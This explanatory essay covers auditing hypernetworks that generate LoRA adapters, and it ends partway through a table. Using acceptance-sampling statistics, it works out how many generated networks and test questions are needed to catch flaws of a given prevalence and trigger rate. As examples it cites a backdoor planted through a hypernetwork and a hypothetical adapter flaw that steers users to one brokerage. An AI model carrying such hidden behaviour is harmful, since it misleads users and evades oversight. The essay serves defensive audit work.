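# Auditing a weight generator or sampling the networks it produces

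## What a weight generator is, and the two ways to audit it

A weight generator is a neural network that outputs the weights of another neural network. Developers normally train a network by starting from some set of weights and adjusting it over thousands of small steps until the network does well on example data. With a generator, they train only the generator this way. They can then run it once to get a finished set of weights for whatever task, document or user they specify. Researchers often call such a system a hypernetwork, and *Parametric Skills* (2026), which turns written descriptions of skills into weights for a language model, defines the term the same way.

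To decide whether a generator's networks are fit for use, an auditor can examine the generator or test a random sample of the networks and infer the quality of the rest. Which method is more informative depends on the kind of fault the auditor is worried about, and that depends on how the generator produces the networks.

A generator is a function H with its own weights φ. It takes a condition c, such as a task description, a document or a user profile, and returns weights H(c). Some generators also take random noise, so the same condition gives a different network on each run. Diffusion models, which turn noise into a finished sample through many small corrections, are one example. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) mentions earlier work that used them to produce both small weight updates and entire networks. Without noise, the networks vary only with their conditions. Sampling networks at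 random then means sampling conditions at random, and someone must specify the pool of conditions to draw from.

A generator can write a whole network. The one in Zhou's *Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models* (2026) writes classifiers of images, graphs and text, computing each weight from a description of its position in the network. Language models are much bigger, and Liu and colleagues consider that generating the parameters of all their modules would take too many computing resources. So developers take an existing language model (the base model), freeze its weights, and generate only a small update to them, called an adapter. The usual form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If W is one of the base model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where B has only k columns and A has only k rows, and k is the rank of the adapter.

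An adapter is much smaller than the matrix it modifies. Each of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model that serves as the base in the next example, has a matrix of 9,216 by 2,304, or about 21.2 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for that matrix takes 8 × (9,216 + 2,304) = 92,160 numbers, or about 2.4 million for all 26 layers. Users talk to the generated network, which is the base model with the adapter added, so testing the base model alone doesn't show how the generated network behaves.

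### From a document to an adapter

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator conditioned on a document. It is meant to let a language model answer questions about the document without having the text in its prompt, where long texts take up time and memory.

The frozen base model first processes the document, and the system records the activations, the vectors of intermediate values that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). A longer document produces more of these vectors, but the adapter must have a fixed shape, so the hypernetwork uses cross-attention. In the simplest version, eight learned query vectors, which are the same for every document, each form a weighted average of a layer's token activations. This produces eight vectors regardless of the document's length. An output layer turns each of the eight into one row of A and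 one column of B, which gives a rank-8 adapter for that layer. The same hypernetwork generates the adapters for the other layers. If the document is too long for one pass, the system splits it into chunks, generates an adapter for each chunk and stacks them, so five chunks give rank 40. The system then applies the adapter to the base model, and the user asks questions without the document in the prompt.

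What makes the output useful is the training. The researchers use context distillation, in which one model plays both teacher and student. The teacher has the document in its prompt. The student is the same model without the document but with the generated adapter. For a question x, an answer y, a document c and frozen base weights θ, the training looks for the φ that minimizes the average of

KL( P(y | x, c; θ) ‖ P(y | x; θ + H(c)) )

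where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero when they agree. Only φ changes. The training set held about 3.2 million distinct texts from educational web pages and question-answering datasets. For each web text a larger model wrote ten questions, and the base model answered them with the text in front of it.

Two features of this recipe matter to an auditor. First, the standard of correctness is the base model's own behavior, including its errors. Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) object in *Internalizer* that this lets a weak teacher control what ends up in the adapter. Second, the questions were all about the document at hand, which causes problems when users ask about something else.

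Generating an adapter is much faster than training one, but the quality of the resulting network depends a good deal on the input. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a test whose questions require facts from several articles, Charakorn and colleagues generated an adapter in about 0.2 seconds, and the resulting network scored 86% of what the base model scored with the text in its prompt. Ordinary context distillation, which trains a new adapter for each document, took 465 seconds with 25 generated questions and reached 75%. On two other long-document tests, the generated adapters reached only 48% and 53%, and context distillation did slightly better on the first of these.

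### Other generators, and how many networks they make

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier system from the same group that generates adapters from written descriptions of tasks. An embedding model turns the description into a vector, and the hypernetwork takes this vector, along with a code for the layer and the type of matrix, and returns A and B for that position. The developers trained the hypernetwork on 479 English-language tasks by backpropagating the error on each task's examples through the generated adapter. On ten benchmarks outside the training set, the base model Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 67.7 with generated adapters and 55.8 without. A single adapter trained on all the tasks averaged 66.3, so tailoring the adapter to each task added little.

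The match between description and task, however, mattered a lot. The test used a generator trained to reproduce nine existing adapters. Its adapters averaged 73.3 when the descriptions fit the task and 51.4 when the descriptions belonged to another task, which is below the base model's score with no adapter. Random strings did less damage than wrong descriptions, with an average of 63.5.

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Profile-to-PEFT, a system that generates adapters for individual users from a summary of each user's history and the past interactions most relevant to the current request. The paper reports that the system, which is intended for services with millions of users, is 33 times faster at deployment than training one adapter per user. Because the profile depends on the request, one person can in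 principle get a new adapter with every question.

Until recently all this worked only on small models. Devine and colleagues, at the company Interval, put the previous limit at 14 billion parameters. Their Internalizer of October 2026 generates document adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. With documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of the tokens correctly, against 63.4% without an adapter. This is the developer's own result, and it measures only how well the model reproduces a document when it gets the correct preceding tokens at each step. Devine and colleagues leave question answering to later work. Still, the Internalizer extends the technique to models of the size that companies deploy.

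Other work increases the number of adapters. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) deals with phones, where training an adapter for each user is computationally infeasible. *MoEGen* (2026) conditions the adapter on the individual input. In *vSFT* (2026), an agent uses a generator to update its own weights repeatedly during a task, in response to verbal feedback from a supervisor.

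Auditing a generator is a separate problem because a generator can produce networks much faster than an auditor can test them. It makes each adapter with a forward pass instead of a training run. At 0.2 seconds per adapter, one GPU running Doc-to-LoRA could produce more than 400,000 adapters in a day, while a test battery that takes ten minutes per network could check 144 on the same hardware. Developers also have a reason to produce many adapters, because the generator takes so much compute to train. Training it took about five days on eight GPUs, or 3.5 million GPU-seconds. The 465-second method could have processed roughly 7,400 documents with that compute, so the generator saves compute overall only after thousands of adapters. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* presents this arrangement as the attraction, since the developer trains the generator once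 and end users then specialize a model by typing text.

A generated adapter also lacks the records that ordinary training leaves: a dataset, a loss curve, and usually a score on held-out examples. The only record that comes with it is the condition given to the generator.

### Flaws and their two kinds of rarity

A flaw is any behavior that would lead the auditor to reject a network. Some flaws arise by accident in a single network. A systematic flaw comes from the generator's weights or the data that shaped them, so it recurs across the networks the generator produces. A systematic flaw is universal if every generated network has it, and conditional if only the networks generated from certain conditions have it.

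Two numbers describe how rare a systematic flaw is. Its prevalence p is the share of generated networks that have it when conditions are drawn from a stated distribution. Its trigger rate r is the probability that one test input makes a flawed network visibly misbehave.

Suppose that, because of something in its training data, a generator only makes adapters that lead the assistant to recommend one brokerage when a user asks about moving a pension. Every network has the flaw, so p = 1, but if one question in 2,000 concerns pension transfers, the trigger rate r is only 0.0005. A tester who asks one of these networks a hundred random questions will miss the flaw about 95% of the time.

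The Internalizer shows how prevalence depends on who uses the generator. Devine and colleagues trained it on documents of at most 4,096 tokens. On documents of 16,384 tokens, its adapters did harm. The model predicted 22 to 25% of tokens correctly with an adapter and 59 to 68% without one. This flaw is conditional on document length, and its trigger rate must be close to 1, since a model that inaccurate would presumably fail on almost any question about the document. Of the 100 PDF documents in their main test set, 17 reach 16,384 tokens, as do 91 of the 100 books in another set. If customers submitted texts like these, up to that length, p would be about 0.17 for the PDFs and 0.91 for the books. The generator would be the same in both cases, so p has no definite value until someone fixes the distribution of conditions.

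An auditor who reads the training setup would think to test length early, but other conditions are harder to guess. Tan and colleagues tested Profile-to-PEFT on the users who differed most from those in training. Adding more training users hardly improved the results, but adding more kinds of user did. As the training set grew from 10 clusters of similar users to 50, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on classification tasks rose from about 0.51 to 0.56. This suggests that conditional flaws will be concentrated in cases unlike any in the training data, such as languages, professions or document types that nobody thought to include.

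When every network has the flaw but few inputs reveal it (p is 1 and r is tiny), the auditor can test any network but needs a great many inputs. The auditor instead needs a great many networks when few have the flaw but nearly every input reveals it (p is tiny and r is near 1), and almost any input will do. A flaw that is rare in both ways is harder to find. If it affects the adapters of one customer in 1,000 and shows on one question in 2,000, a random pairing of network and question reveals it once in two million tries on average.

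### What the auditor looks at

Weight generators raise a question from alignment theory that Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in their 2018 essay series *Embedded Agency*, call subsystem alignment, which is whether the parts a system builds serve the aims of the whole. In their example, an agent that wants to save the world needs money, so it sets up a sub-agent concerned only with money, which may then propose plans that bring in money but wreck the larger purpose. Such parts can also arise by accident when a system searches a space of possibilities rich enough to contain optimizers. A weight generator builds whole networks, and the developer's intention can get lost both in setting the generator's training objective and in the generator's production of each network. This can happen even if the generator has no aims of its own, and nothing in the systems above suggests that it has any,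 because faithfully imitating a poor teacher is enough. The question becomes more pressing as the chain grows longer. Zhou has a generator produce another generator, through up to three generated levels, before the final network appears, and the agent in *vSFT* both requests the update and receives it.

One way to audit is to inspect the generator. The auditor needs its weights, the means to run it on chosen conditions while recording its internal activations, and preferably the training data and code. The auditor then studies the mechanisms that all the generated networks share. The Internalizer, for instance, adds to every adapter a block that does not depend on the document, which is an obvious place to look for a universal flaw. Training data can be just as useful. Doc-to-LoRA describes how its training questions were written, and a reader can predict from this that adapters will have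 trouble with unrelated questions before testing any of them. The resulting claim is about a cause and has the form "this generator contains (or we found no sign of) a mechanism that produces flaw X". If correct, it covers networks that do not exist yet, including those from conditions nobody would have sampled. However, it does not include an error rate. How much a clean result is worth depends on whether the method would have found the mechanism if it were there, which the auditor has to establish separately.

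The other way is to sample the networks the generator produces. The auditor doesn't need to know how the generator works, but does need a pool of conditions that resembles real use, permission to run the generator on a random draw from that pool, and a set of test inputs for the resulting networks. The auditor then applies acceptance sampling, a decision rule used in factory inspection that accepts or rejects the whole population based on the number of failures in the sample. This supports a statistical claim, such as "with 95% confidence, fewer than one network in a hundred carries a flaw that these tests would catch." The claim covers only flaws the tests can detect and networks generated from conditions like those in the pool, so it no longer holds once users start to send in a different kind of condition.

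No published study appears to have run both audits on the same weight generator, so a comparison has to draw on experiments with ordinary networks and on calculation. The calculation for sampling, at least, is old and well understood.

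## How many networks to test for a flaw that all or many share

Inspectors have used acceptance sampling plans, such as the US military's MIL-STD-105, to check factory deliveries. An auditor can apply the same method to a generator's output, but that output has no fixed size because the generator can always make more networks.

### The procedure

The auditor first defines the population as one version of the generator and one distribution of conditions, such as the documents that paying customers uploaded last month. Retraining the generator creates a new population, and results from the old version carry over only with an extra assumption. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that, for self-driving cars, fatality-free miles driven by one version count fully toward another only if the assessor is certain that the other is at least as safe.

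The auditor next has to define a failure, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a network can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared 20 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, under different random seeds and temperatures (the temperature sets how random the output is). The verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict of the 20 only 92.5% of the time. With three answers, agreement rose to 95%. So the auditor has to fix the settings, the number of answers per question and the way to combine them. A majority vote won't suit every flaw. If one answer in 20 explains how to make a weapon, the network passes the vote, but most auditors would still want to reject it.

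The auditor also has to decide what to count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, criticizes Anthropic's figures for Claude 2 on this point. Anthropic reported harmful output on four of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that elicit harmful output but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users experience. To estimate how many of a generator's networks are flawed, the auditor needs to count networks, because a thousand questions to one network still sample only one member of the population.

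The auditor then sets the tolerable prevalence, which is the share of failing networks at which the population becomes unacceptable, and two error risks. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a population that bad, and the producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a good one. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* defines both for tests of aircraft computers. To calculate the producer's risk, the auditor has to specify what share of failing networks a good population can have, since few generators will be perfect.

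Finally, the auditor draws conditions at random from the pool, runs the generator on each, tests the resulting networks and applies a decision rule written down beforehand. The draws must be independent, and they are not if, for example, fifty of the documents come from one customer. If the population fails and the developer repairs the generator, the auditor restarts the count from zero.

### The zero-failure rule

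The simplest plan accepts the population only if every network in the sample passes. Suppose a share p of all networks would fail. One random network passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep the consumer's risk at 5% or less, the auditor needs (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

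n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05. The last column of the table assumes ten minutes of testing per network on one GPU.

| Tolerable prevalence | Networks, 95% confidence | Networks, 99% confidence | Testing time at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 2 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3 weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 7 months |

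The same numbers appear in work on other kinds of rare failure. Kaur gives 299, 2,995 and 29,956 for harmful answers from AI models, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives 2,995 for errors in software that reads financial documents.

The formula does not include the size of the population, so a sample of 299 is as effective for a generator that will make ten million networks as for one that will make ten thousand. Only a small, closed batch needs a smaller sample. For example, if a developer made exactly 1,000 networks and ten were flawed, a sample of about 260 would include at least one flawed network with 95% probability.

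For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so n is roughly 3/p. Conversely, if n networks show no failure, the upper limit on the prevalence is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning behind it, that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. The rule works well even for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a method for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms in 20 components and calculates an exact upper limit of 13.9%, compared with 15% from the rule. For 520 clean prompts, Kaur calculates 0.57%, compared with 0.58% from the rule.

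The 5% is a convention, and the stakes may call for a stricter standard. Kaur derives the standard from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who thinks approving an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, should ask for evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. If the choice is between a flawless generator and one with 1% flawed networks, 299 clean networks shift the odds by a factor of only 20, and the regulator needs 459. Kaur's figure is 915 because the test must distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.5%, which is harder than distinguishing it from zero.

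### Allowing a failure

For the same consumer's risk, a zero-failure plan needs fewer tests than plans that allow failures, but it more often rejects generators that are better than the limit. With a tolerable prevalence of 1%, testing 299 networks and allowing no failures carries the same consumer's risk as testing 473 and allowing one, or testing 628 and allowing two.

| True prevalence | Rejected: 299 tested, none may fail | Rejected: 473 tested, one may fail | Rejected: 628 tested, two may fail |
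|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 68% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 8% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The zero-failure plan rejects more than three in four generators with a true prevalence of 0.5%, half the tolerable level. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the pass rate as about 22%. To have a 95% chance of passing, a developer needs a prevalence no higher than about one in 5,800 under the zero-failure plan, or about one in 1,330 if the plan allows one failure.

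Whether the larger sample is worthwhile depends on how much compute a rejection would require. The 174 additional networks take 29 GPU-hours at ten minutes each. If rejection means retraining a generator like Doc-to-LoRA, that takes about 970 GPU-hours. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, the larger sample lowers the chance of a needless rejection by about 18 percentage points, which saves about 170 GPU-hours on average. Butler and Finelli find a similar pattern in life tests of hardware, where the bad system fails ten times as often as the good one. With the producer's risk at 5%, a test that stops at the first failure accepts the bad system about half the time, while one that waits for the third failure accepts it about 2% of the time.

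The auditor has to choose the plan before testing. Starting with 299 networks and testing 174 more if one fails, in order to switch to the plan that allows one failure, raises the chance of accepting a population with 1% flawed networks from 5% to 7.6%.

### A flaw in every network

A universal flaw has a prevalence of 1, so the only unknown is its trigger rate r. Suppose r is the same in every network, and the auditor tests each of N networks on m independent inputs. Each input fails to trigger the flaw with probability 1 − r, so the whole audit misses it with probability (1 − r)^(N × m). This probability depends only on the total number of inputs, N × m, so they can all go to one network or each to a different one. The zero-failure formula, with r in place of p and test inputs in place of networks, gives 2,995 inputs for a trigger rate of one in 1,000 and 2,995,731 for one in a million.

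Finding the brokerage flaw with 95% probability takes 5,990 random questions, because the flaw shows only on questions about moving a pension, which are one in 2,000. Butler and Finelli make the same point about running time. If a computer fails once in 10^10 hours on average, testing one copy until it fails takes an expected 1.14 million years. Running ten thousand copies side by side shortens this to 114 years, but the total number of hours stays the same.

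If every network has the flaw and it shows on at least 95% of inputs, asking one network one question is enough to meet the 5% standard. If the flaw is well hidden, putting more questions to a second network is no more useful than putting them to the first.

An auditor rarely knows that a flaw is universal, which is a reason to spread the questions over several networks. If only half the networks have the flaw, an auditor who tests a single network has a 50% chance of picking one without it, and no number of questions to that network will reveal the flaw. With five networks, the chance that none has the flaw is about 3%. Producing the extra networks takes little work compared with the testing.

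Spreading the questions across networks helps only if the questions vary too. If an auditor tests 299 networks with a new random set of 100 questions each, that makes 29,900 independent questions, enough to expose a universal flaw that about one question in 10,000 triggers. The auditor would almost certainly find the brokerage flaw. But if every network gets the same 100 questions, there is a 95% chance that none of them concerns a pension transfer, in which case all 299 networks pass.

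### What a clean sample supports

When a flaw is neither universal nor obvious, a random network fails its test with probability p × s, where p is the prevalence of the flaw and s is the probability that the test detects it in a network that has it. If no sampled network fails, the auditor can put an upper bound on p × s, but that bound applies to p itself only if s is close to 1. For example, if the flaw appears on one question in 1,000 and the auditor asks each network 100 questions, s is about 0.095. Ruling out a prevalence of 1% then takes about 3,150 networks, rather than the 299 needed with a perfect test.

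A clean result also holds only for conditions like those in the pool. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* limits its clean result to the kinds of component in its sample and offers no guarantee for others. Kaur proves that some such limit is unavoidable. A system can pass nearly every test and still fail throughout a region of inputs that the test distribution almost never includes, even if real use consists mostly of that region.

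Existing test sets differ from real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. On one measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. Kaur notes that the comparison covers ordinary use. The test prompts may well resemble real attacks more closely.

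The 95% means that the plan accepts a population with 1% or more failing networks at most 5% of the time. People also tend to misread it as the probability that an accepted generator is good, but that probability also depends on how many bad generators developers submit. Suppose nine out of ten submitted generators had exactly 1% failing networks and the tenth had none. The zero-failure plan would reject most of the bad ones, but 31% of the generators it accepted would still be bad.

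### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation regulators asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not show that software meets such a requirement. Both papers concern single programs, but the same arithmetic applies to trigger rates and to prevalence.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under a standard model of random failures, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The observer can therefore give only even odds that it will run for another t₀ hours without failing. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years. Someone who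 can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds on a million must essentially believe, before the test begins, that the program will run for a million hours without failing.

They also consider how far to trust a new product when every earlier product of the same process has succeeded, which is close to the problem of a weight generator. After n successes in n trials, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). They found this formula of little use for software, since companies finish few comparable projects and no one can measure how similar two projects are. A weight generator largely removes both difficulties, because the same network makes every product and an auditor can order thousands. After 299 clean networks, the next one passes with probability 300/301, or 99.7%, but the chance that the next 299 all pass is only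 about one half. One GPU running Doc-to-LoRA produces about 400,000 networks in a day, and the chance that the next 400,000 all pass is less than one in 1,000.

Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion as Littlewood and Strigini, except that they consider testing manageable when a system receives few inputs in use and testers can run those inputs quickly. For a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours, testing takes 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs per second, but 16 days for one with a single input per month if each test lasts a tenth of a second. They set this exception aside because flight computers are never that slow.

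Testing might be practical for a personal adapter. Suppose the adapter answers 20 questions before the user discards it, and the auditor wants the chance that any of those answers is dangerous to be below one in 1,000. The trigger rate must then be below one in 20,000. For a universal flaw, about 60,000 clean answers would show this, which would take 17 hours at one answer per second. But a service that issues 400,000 such adapters a day could still give dangerous answers to as many as 400 users a day. For the service as a whole, the requirement is as strict as those in aviation.

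Faster computers have moved the limit on what testing can show. At one answer per second, the three million questions needed for a trigger rate of one in a million take 35 GPU-days, which many companies could afford. A rate of one in a billion needs three billion questions, which take 95 GPU-years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stand by their earlier argument but deny that it set a fixed numerical limit, such as the one in 10,000 that others had attributed to them. What a tester can show depends on the system and the budget. They add that when testing becomes cheap, the main source of doubt becomes the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. This matters a great deal for language models, where the oracle is often another model. If that model misses half of all bad answers, the auditor needs twice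 as many questions. Asking more questions will not reveal a kind of bad answer that the oracle always misses.

Other engineers reject the statistical approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, dispute that software fails at random as hardware does, and point out that the industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts such statistics while the aviation standard DO-178C rejects them. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their counterexamples break the conditions of the statistical model, which requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Butler and Finelli had already addressed the underlying worry by pointing out that a program is either correct or not, but its inputs arrive unpredictably, and so do its errors. The objection is weak for an audit of a generator, because the auditor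 draws the conditions and questions at random. It is stronger when someone uses the result to predict failures among real users, whose requests arrive in clusters.

Testers can get around the limit by using tests that trigger failures more often. Kaur compares random prompts with a red-team campaign, in which experts try to provoke harmful behavior. In an invented example, the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single campaign that finds nothing then gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean random prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. But the tester has to know the 90% figure, which requires trying the campaign on a model known to have the flaw, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report this figure. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. An auditor who suspects the brokerage flaw can find it in minutes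 by asking about pensions, but random questions are meant for flaws that nobody suspects.

Another way is to use evidence from outside the test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) develops a method for assessors who can justify only part of a prior opinion. The method uses the least favorable prior opinion consistent with that part. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the approach to a nuclear protection system that must have a failure rate below one in 10,000 and that an assessor is 70% confident contains no faults. If the tests are independent, about 21,000 without a failure raise the worst-case confidence in that bound to 95%. The zero-failure rule requires 29,956, although its 95% means something different. So even a strong prior opinion reduces the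 number of tests by less than a third. It is more useful for long-term prediction, because the probability that a system never fails is at least the probability that it has no faults.

These savings disappear if the tests are less independent than they look. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because correlated tests can all pass even when the failure rate is high.

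A developer can also release the product in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the reasoning for airliners. A new type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, whereas the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by the time of that paper. The regulator can ask for confidence in a small fleet's first six months, then use the record from those months to judge the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping, for self-driving cars.

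For a generator, the developer might release 30 networks after the 299 clean ones. By the reasoning of Littlewood and Strigini, the chance that all 30 pass is 91%, and if they do, the next release can be slightly larger. Releasing networks in stages limits how many people have a flawed network when the first failure appears, provided that someone notices the failure and the early users submit the same kinds of conditions as the later ones. It does not make a failure any less likely by the time the generator has produced 400,000 networks, because the chances of passing each stage multiply to the same figure as before.

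## How many networks to test for a flaw confined to rare conditions

A flaw in a generator may affect only some of the networks it produces. In *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?*, Lai, Phan and colleagues (2022) corrupted one of 100 participants who shared a generator of image classifiers. On one dataset, this created a backdoor in the classifiers of ten other participants. To find such a flaw, an auditor has to sample enough networks to include a flawed one, then test that network on enough inputs to trigger the flaw.

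### Dividing the budget between networks and questions

If each question exposes the flaw with probability r, m independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − r)^m, so the test catches a flawed network with probability s = 1 − (1 − r)^m. Since a random network fails its test with probability ps, where p is the flaw's prevalence, a sample of n networks contains at least one failure with probability

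1 − (1 − ps)^n

Setting this to 95% gives the zero-failure formula with ps in place of p. The table covers a flaw that one network in 1,000 has and one question in 100 exposes (p = 0.001, r = 0.01).

| Questions per network | Chance of exposing a flawed network | Networks needed | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 299,572 | 299,572 |
| 10 | 10% | 31,329 | 313,290 |
| 100 | 63% | 4,724 | 472,400 |
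| 300 | 95% | 3,149 | 944,700 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2,995 | 2,995,000 |

The auditor needs the fewest questions in total when each one goes to a new network. Each question has a one in 100,000 chance of exposing the flaw, however the auditor distributes them. But with 100 questions per network, the successes cluster on the few flawed networks, and the extra ones are redundant because the auditor needs only one.

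Against this, the auditor has to generate every network before testing it. Let a be the cost of generating a network and b the cost of asking a question. The audit costs n(a + bm), and since n is roughly 3/(ps), the best m is the one that minimizes (a + bm)/s. When rm is small, s is close to rm(1 − rm/2), and the ratio is approximately

a/(rm) + b/r + a/2 + bm/2

Only the first and last terms depend on m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at m = √(2a/(br)). The prevalence p drops out, so the auditor can choose m without guessing it, but still needs a value for r. The sensible choice is the lowest trigger rate worth catching.

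With Doc-to-LoRA's 0.2 seconds per adapter, one second per question and r = 0.01, the best m is about 6. The audit then takes about 51,000 networks and 88 GPU-hours, compared with 100 GPU-hours at one question per network and 131 at a hundred, so a rough choice of m is good enough. Fast generation helps the auditor as well as the developer. If the auditor had to train each network for 465 seconds, as in ordinary context distillation, the best m would be about 200 and the audit would take 27 GPU-days. (The square-root formula gives an m of 305 in this case, but rm is then too large for the approximation.)

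Even at that speed, finding the flaw in the earlier example, which affects one customer in 1,000 and shows on one question in 2,000, takes about six million pairs of network and question, or 83 GPU-days at 1.2 seconds per pair. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, write that estimating very rare failures with tight bounds takes a prohibitive number of model runs. Merely ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes the 299,572 tests in the table's first row. The time per test matters just as much as the number of tests. Those tests take three and a half days at one second each, but nearly six years if each is a ten-minute agent task.

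The trigger rate also depends on how the auditor collects the answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Some of the increase could come from the automated judge, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests. But Olmo-3-7B reached only 18% under the same judge, so the judge's error rate must be well below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers. An auditor who turns the randomness off would miss the flaw on most of these requests, however many networks the sample contained. It is safer to use the settings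 customers get and check the few flagged answers by hand.

### Small batches, clusters and missing conditions

The formula assumes an unlimited supply of networks, independent draws, and a pool of conditions that matches real use. It can be badly wrong when one of these assumptions fails.

Sampling saves almost no testing when the flaw may be in a single network of a small batch. Suppose a company orders 1,000 networks, one for each of its branches, and exactly one is flawed. With p = 0.001, the formula gives a sample size of 2,995, three times as many networks as exist. In a closed batch, the chance that a sample of n includes the flawed network is n/1,000, so the auditor has to test 950 networks for a 95% chance of including it. Even then, the test may miss the flaw. If one question in 100 exposes it and each network gets 100 questions, testing the entire batch finds the flaw only 63% of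 the time. To raise that to 95%, the auditor would need to ask all 1,000 networks 299 questions each.

Clustered draws cause the opposite error, because the auditor has less evidence than the sample size suggests. Suppose an auditor has 30 real documents and asks a language model to write 100 variations on each, which makes 3,000 conditions in 30 clusters. If the flaw has a correlation of 0.5 between networks in the same cluster, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.5 = 50.5. The 3,000 networks then provide about as much evidence as 59 independent ones. If all of them pass, the auditor can rule out a prevalence above about 5%, whereas 3,000 independent networks would rule out a prevalence above 0.1%.

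If the flaw occurs in a few kinds of document and affects half of the networks generated from each, the correlation is roughly this high. An auditor who tests 100 networks from an affected kind will almost certainly notice the flaw. More variations don't reduce the risk that none of the 30 documents is of an affected kind. With 1,000 variations per document, the sample is still equivalent to only 60 independent networks. With 300 documents and ten variations on each, the same 3,000 networks are equivalent to about 545.

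A clean result is also weaker if the pool lacks conditions that occur in real use. After 299 clean networks, the upper limit on the prevalence is about 1%, but if 2% of real requests are of a kind missing from the pool, the prevalence in real use could be as high as 3%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such gaps can open after release, because users find new applications for a model and attackers adapt to it.

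A pool that resembles real use on average can still miss rare conditions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) proves that two distributions of risk scores can be arbitrarily close on two standard measures of distance and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, once the deployment is large enough. The remedy is to keep comparing incoming conditions with the pool, and to test networks generated from any new kind of condition before customers rely on them.

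### Sampling every stratum

Auditors often have some idea which conditions might cause trouble. They can divide the conditions into strata, such as one for each combination of language and document type, and draw a fixed number of networks from each stratum instead of drawing from the whole pool.

Suppose there are 200 strata, and in one of them half of the networks are flawed. An auditor tests five networks from every stratum, 1,000 in all. If the test is perfect, the auditor misses the flaw only when all five networks from the bad stratum happen to be sound, which has a probability of 0.5^5, or about 3%. The auditor therefore catches the flaw 97% of the time. If the test exposes only 63% of flawed networks, the auditor catches it 85% of the time.

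How much better this is than simple random sampling depends on how common the bad stratum is.

| Share of requests in the bad stratum | 1,000 random networks | Five from each of 200 strata |
|---|---|---|
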